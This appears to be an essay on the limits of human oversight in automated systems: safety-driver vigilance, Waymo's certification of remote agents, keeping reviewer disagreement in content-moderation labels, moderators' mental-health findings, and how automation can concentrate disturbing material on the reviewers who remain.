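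*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that attention fades in realistic driving, surveillance and military monitoring, as well as in the laboratory. This is its reply to researchers who think the decline is a product of laboratory tasks that force people to watch for nothing. A stronger objection is that results from ordinary motorists may not apply to trained safety drivers. The Uber operator was a professional safety driver, but one case can't show how common the problem is among professionals.

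Supervising passively for a long time can also make people's corrections worse. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* explains that people who have only been supervising may struggle to understand a failure and choose the right action. A late swerve, like late braking, is a poor example for the model to copy. A developer can estimate how many failures its safety drivers miss by having rested reviewers watch a random sample of the recordings. If the reviewers find 20 moments when the driver should have taken over, and the driver did so in 15, the driver caught about 75%, assuming the reviewers missed none.

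### How Waymo checks its remote agents

A remote agent faces a different problem from a safety driver, because the agent deals with short requests and doesn't watch one car for hours. Waymo's letter to Markey describes how the company selects and manages agents:

- Applicants take tests of colour vision and spatial recognition.
- Trainees shadow experienced agents, practise on recorded events and work on the live system under supervision. They must pass a test for each type of request they will handle.
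- Waymo scores agents on correctness and handling time. Team leaders coach them every month, using a sample of their past events.
- An agent who makes a mistake loses certification at once and has to retrain before returning to live work. All agents recertify every six months.

These measures are sensible, but some could work against each other. Scoring people on speed discourages a second look at an unclear scene. Instant decertification keeps a confused agent away from the cars but also gives agents a reason not to report their own mistakes. Interiano wrote that Aurora investigates what caused an error and may change its tools or procedures, and that staff can report fatigue without retaliation. However, Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while Waymo's typical shifts last nine hours.

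Sampling is a weak way to find rare errors here, just as it is in the random audits of driving logs. Hidden test scenes based on known difficult cases would be more efficient. Waymo says it trains agents on recorded events, but it doesn't say whether it also inserts such events into their live work.

The certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025 and spent several days at one of the sites. Waymo says the audit confirmed that its practices follow the industry's guide to remote assistance. The letter does not include a measured error rate, and Waymo withheld its incident records and manuals as confidential. Outsiders therefore can't check how often agents are wrong, how often the car rejects a wrong answer, or how many agents lose their certification. Waymo could publish an error rate on test scenes without revealing much about how its software works.

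### When to keep a disagreement

Majority voting works when mistakes are random and most people know enough to judge. It fails when only a few reviewers understand the post. Suppose a word is a slur when outsiders use it but friendly between members of a group, and one reviewer in five knows the friendly use. In a panel of five, the informed reviewers form a majority only 6% of the time. Adding reviewers makes this worse, and in a panel of 15 the figure falls to 0.4%.

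But 67% of the panels of five include at least one informed reviewer. If one well-explained objection is enough to send the post to a specialist, the platform will catch most of these cases. Reviewers should therefore be able to give a reason with their vote, such as "the speaker is using this about themselves". A reason is also more useful than the reviewer's ethnicity or religion, which doesn't guarantee that the reviewer knows the usage and which a platform generally shouldn't record.

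Even people who know the usage may disagree about whether the platform should allow it. Staff can preserve that disagreement in the training label. If three of five informed reviewers consider a post harmful, staff can label it 0.6 instead of 1. A well-trained classifier will then give similar posts a middling score, and the two-threshold system will send them to a person. A label of 1 would teach the classifier to give them scores high enough for automatic removal.

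In driving, disagreement more often means that a labeller has missed something. If two labellers disagree about whether a bus has its stop arm out, a better camera view will usually settle it. But if five people watch a clip of an officer's gesture and can't agree on what it means, their disagreement is the useful label, because a car that sees the same gesture should wait or ask for advice.

### What the work does to moderators

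Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 moderators recruited mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. Nearly four in five earned $30,000 a year or less. The researchers also studied 19 moderators in the Seattle area and compared them with 26 technical support workers and data labellers. The Seattle participants had clinical interviews as well as questionnaires:

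| | International moderators | US moderators | US comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), by questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | n/a | 5.3% | 0% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | n/a | 15.8% | 0% |

On the questionnaires, five of the 19 US moderators appeared to have PTSD, but interviewers diagnosed it in only one. The high questionnaire figures are therefore better read as signs of distress than as diagnoses. They were also high in the comparison group, and the questionnaire differences between the two US groups were not statistically significant.

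Gauthier and colleagues report that moderators were eight times as likely as the comparison group to have a current mood disorder. That ratio comes from three cases among the moderators and none in the comparison group. If both groups had the same risk, all three cases would still fall among the moderators about 7% of the time. The researchers did not assess anyone before the job began, so they can't show that moderation caused the disorders. The work may still be harmful, since the international moderators reported an average of 13 unwanted memories of work material in two weeks.

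Moderators who viewed distressing content for more hours a day did not clearly have worse symptoms. But most participants viewed it for four hours or less a day, so the study couldn't show what longer exposure does. Moderators who rated their workplace culture as worse had more symptoms of depression. A bad workplace may contribute to depression, but depressed people may also judge their workplace more harshly.

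Employers often offer training in coping with stress. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators in such a programme at the outsourcing company TaskUs. Average secondary traumatic stress, meaning distress from exposure to other people's trauma, hardly changed over roughly a year (21.1 to 21.2 on a scale from 10 to 50). Burnout and resilience worsened slightly.

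The researchers work for TaskUs. They had no comparison group, so we don't know what would have happened without the programme. Only 131 people completed the last survey. Their average stress score at the start was 20.2, which means the other 180 had started at about 21.8. Some of the 180 had not worked there long enough, but others may have left because of the work. The final average could therefore look better than it should.

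There is more direct support for changing how the material looks. *HateBuffer (2025)* summarises earlier experiments in which greyscale and blurred images improved moderators' emotional responses without making their decisions worse. In another version, moderators could reveal only the parts they needed to see. *AURA (2024)* lists other measures, including muting the sound, controlling the speed of videos and playing Tetris straight after viewing. Well-meant measures can also backfire, and Savio and colleagues cite a study in which experienced moderators reported more stress after breaks with cute or awe-inspiring pictures.

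Gauthier and colleagues recommend limits on daily exposure and longer periods on other work. Such rotation seems reasonable, but their study didn't test it. *Wellbeing-Centered UX (2025)* notes that long-term studies of moderators are scarce, so designers borrow evidence from emergency dispatchers, journalists and social workers. A dispatcher's work differs from a moderator's in important ways, since few dispatchers make a decision every 10 to 30 seconds.

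### Whether automation leaves people the worst cases

Having software screen posts first can spare people a lot of disturbing material, but the effect on each reviewer depends on staffing. Suppose ten reviewers share 10,000 posts a day, 200 of them disturbing, so each reviewer sees 20 disturbing posts. Software then takes over 9,000 of the posts, including half of the disturbing ones. That leaves 1,000 posts for people to review, of which 100 (10%) are disturbing. If all ten reviewers stay, each sees 10 disturbing posts a day, but if only one stays, that person sees all 100.

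| Reviewers kept | Posts per reviewer per day | Disturbing posts per reviewer per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 5 | 200 | 20 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 |

If the platform keeps all ten reviewers, each sees half as many disturbing posts as before. If it cuts staff in line with the workload, the one remaining reviewer sees five times as many. The second outcome is a real danger because saving on staff is a major reason to automate. There seems to be little direct evidence on how individual exposure has changed at the large platforms, although they could measure it from their own logs.

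Some of the most disturbing posts are easy to judge. Software can recognise a copy of a known execution video, while a coded joke may be hard to interpret but mild to look at. A platform can therefore automate the review of the most graphic material first, and accept a few more wrongful removals there to spare its reviewers. Reviewers would still have to look at some of this material, because users can appeal. They would also lose the harmless posts that used to come between the disturbing ones, so the platform would need to schedule other work or breaks to replace them.
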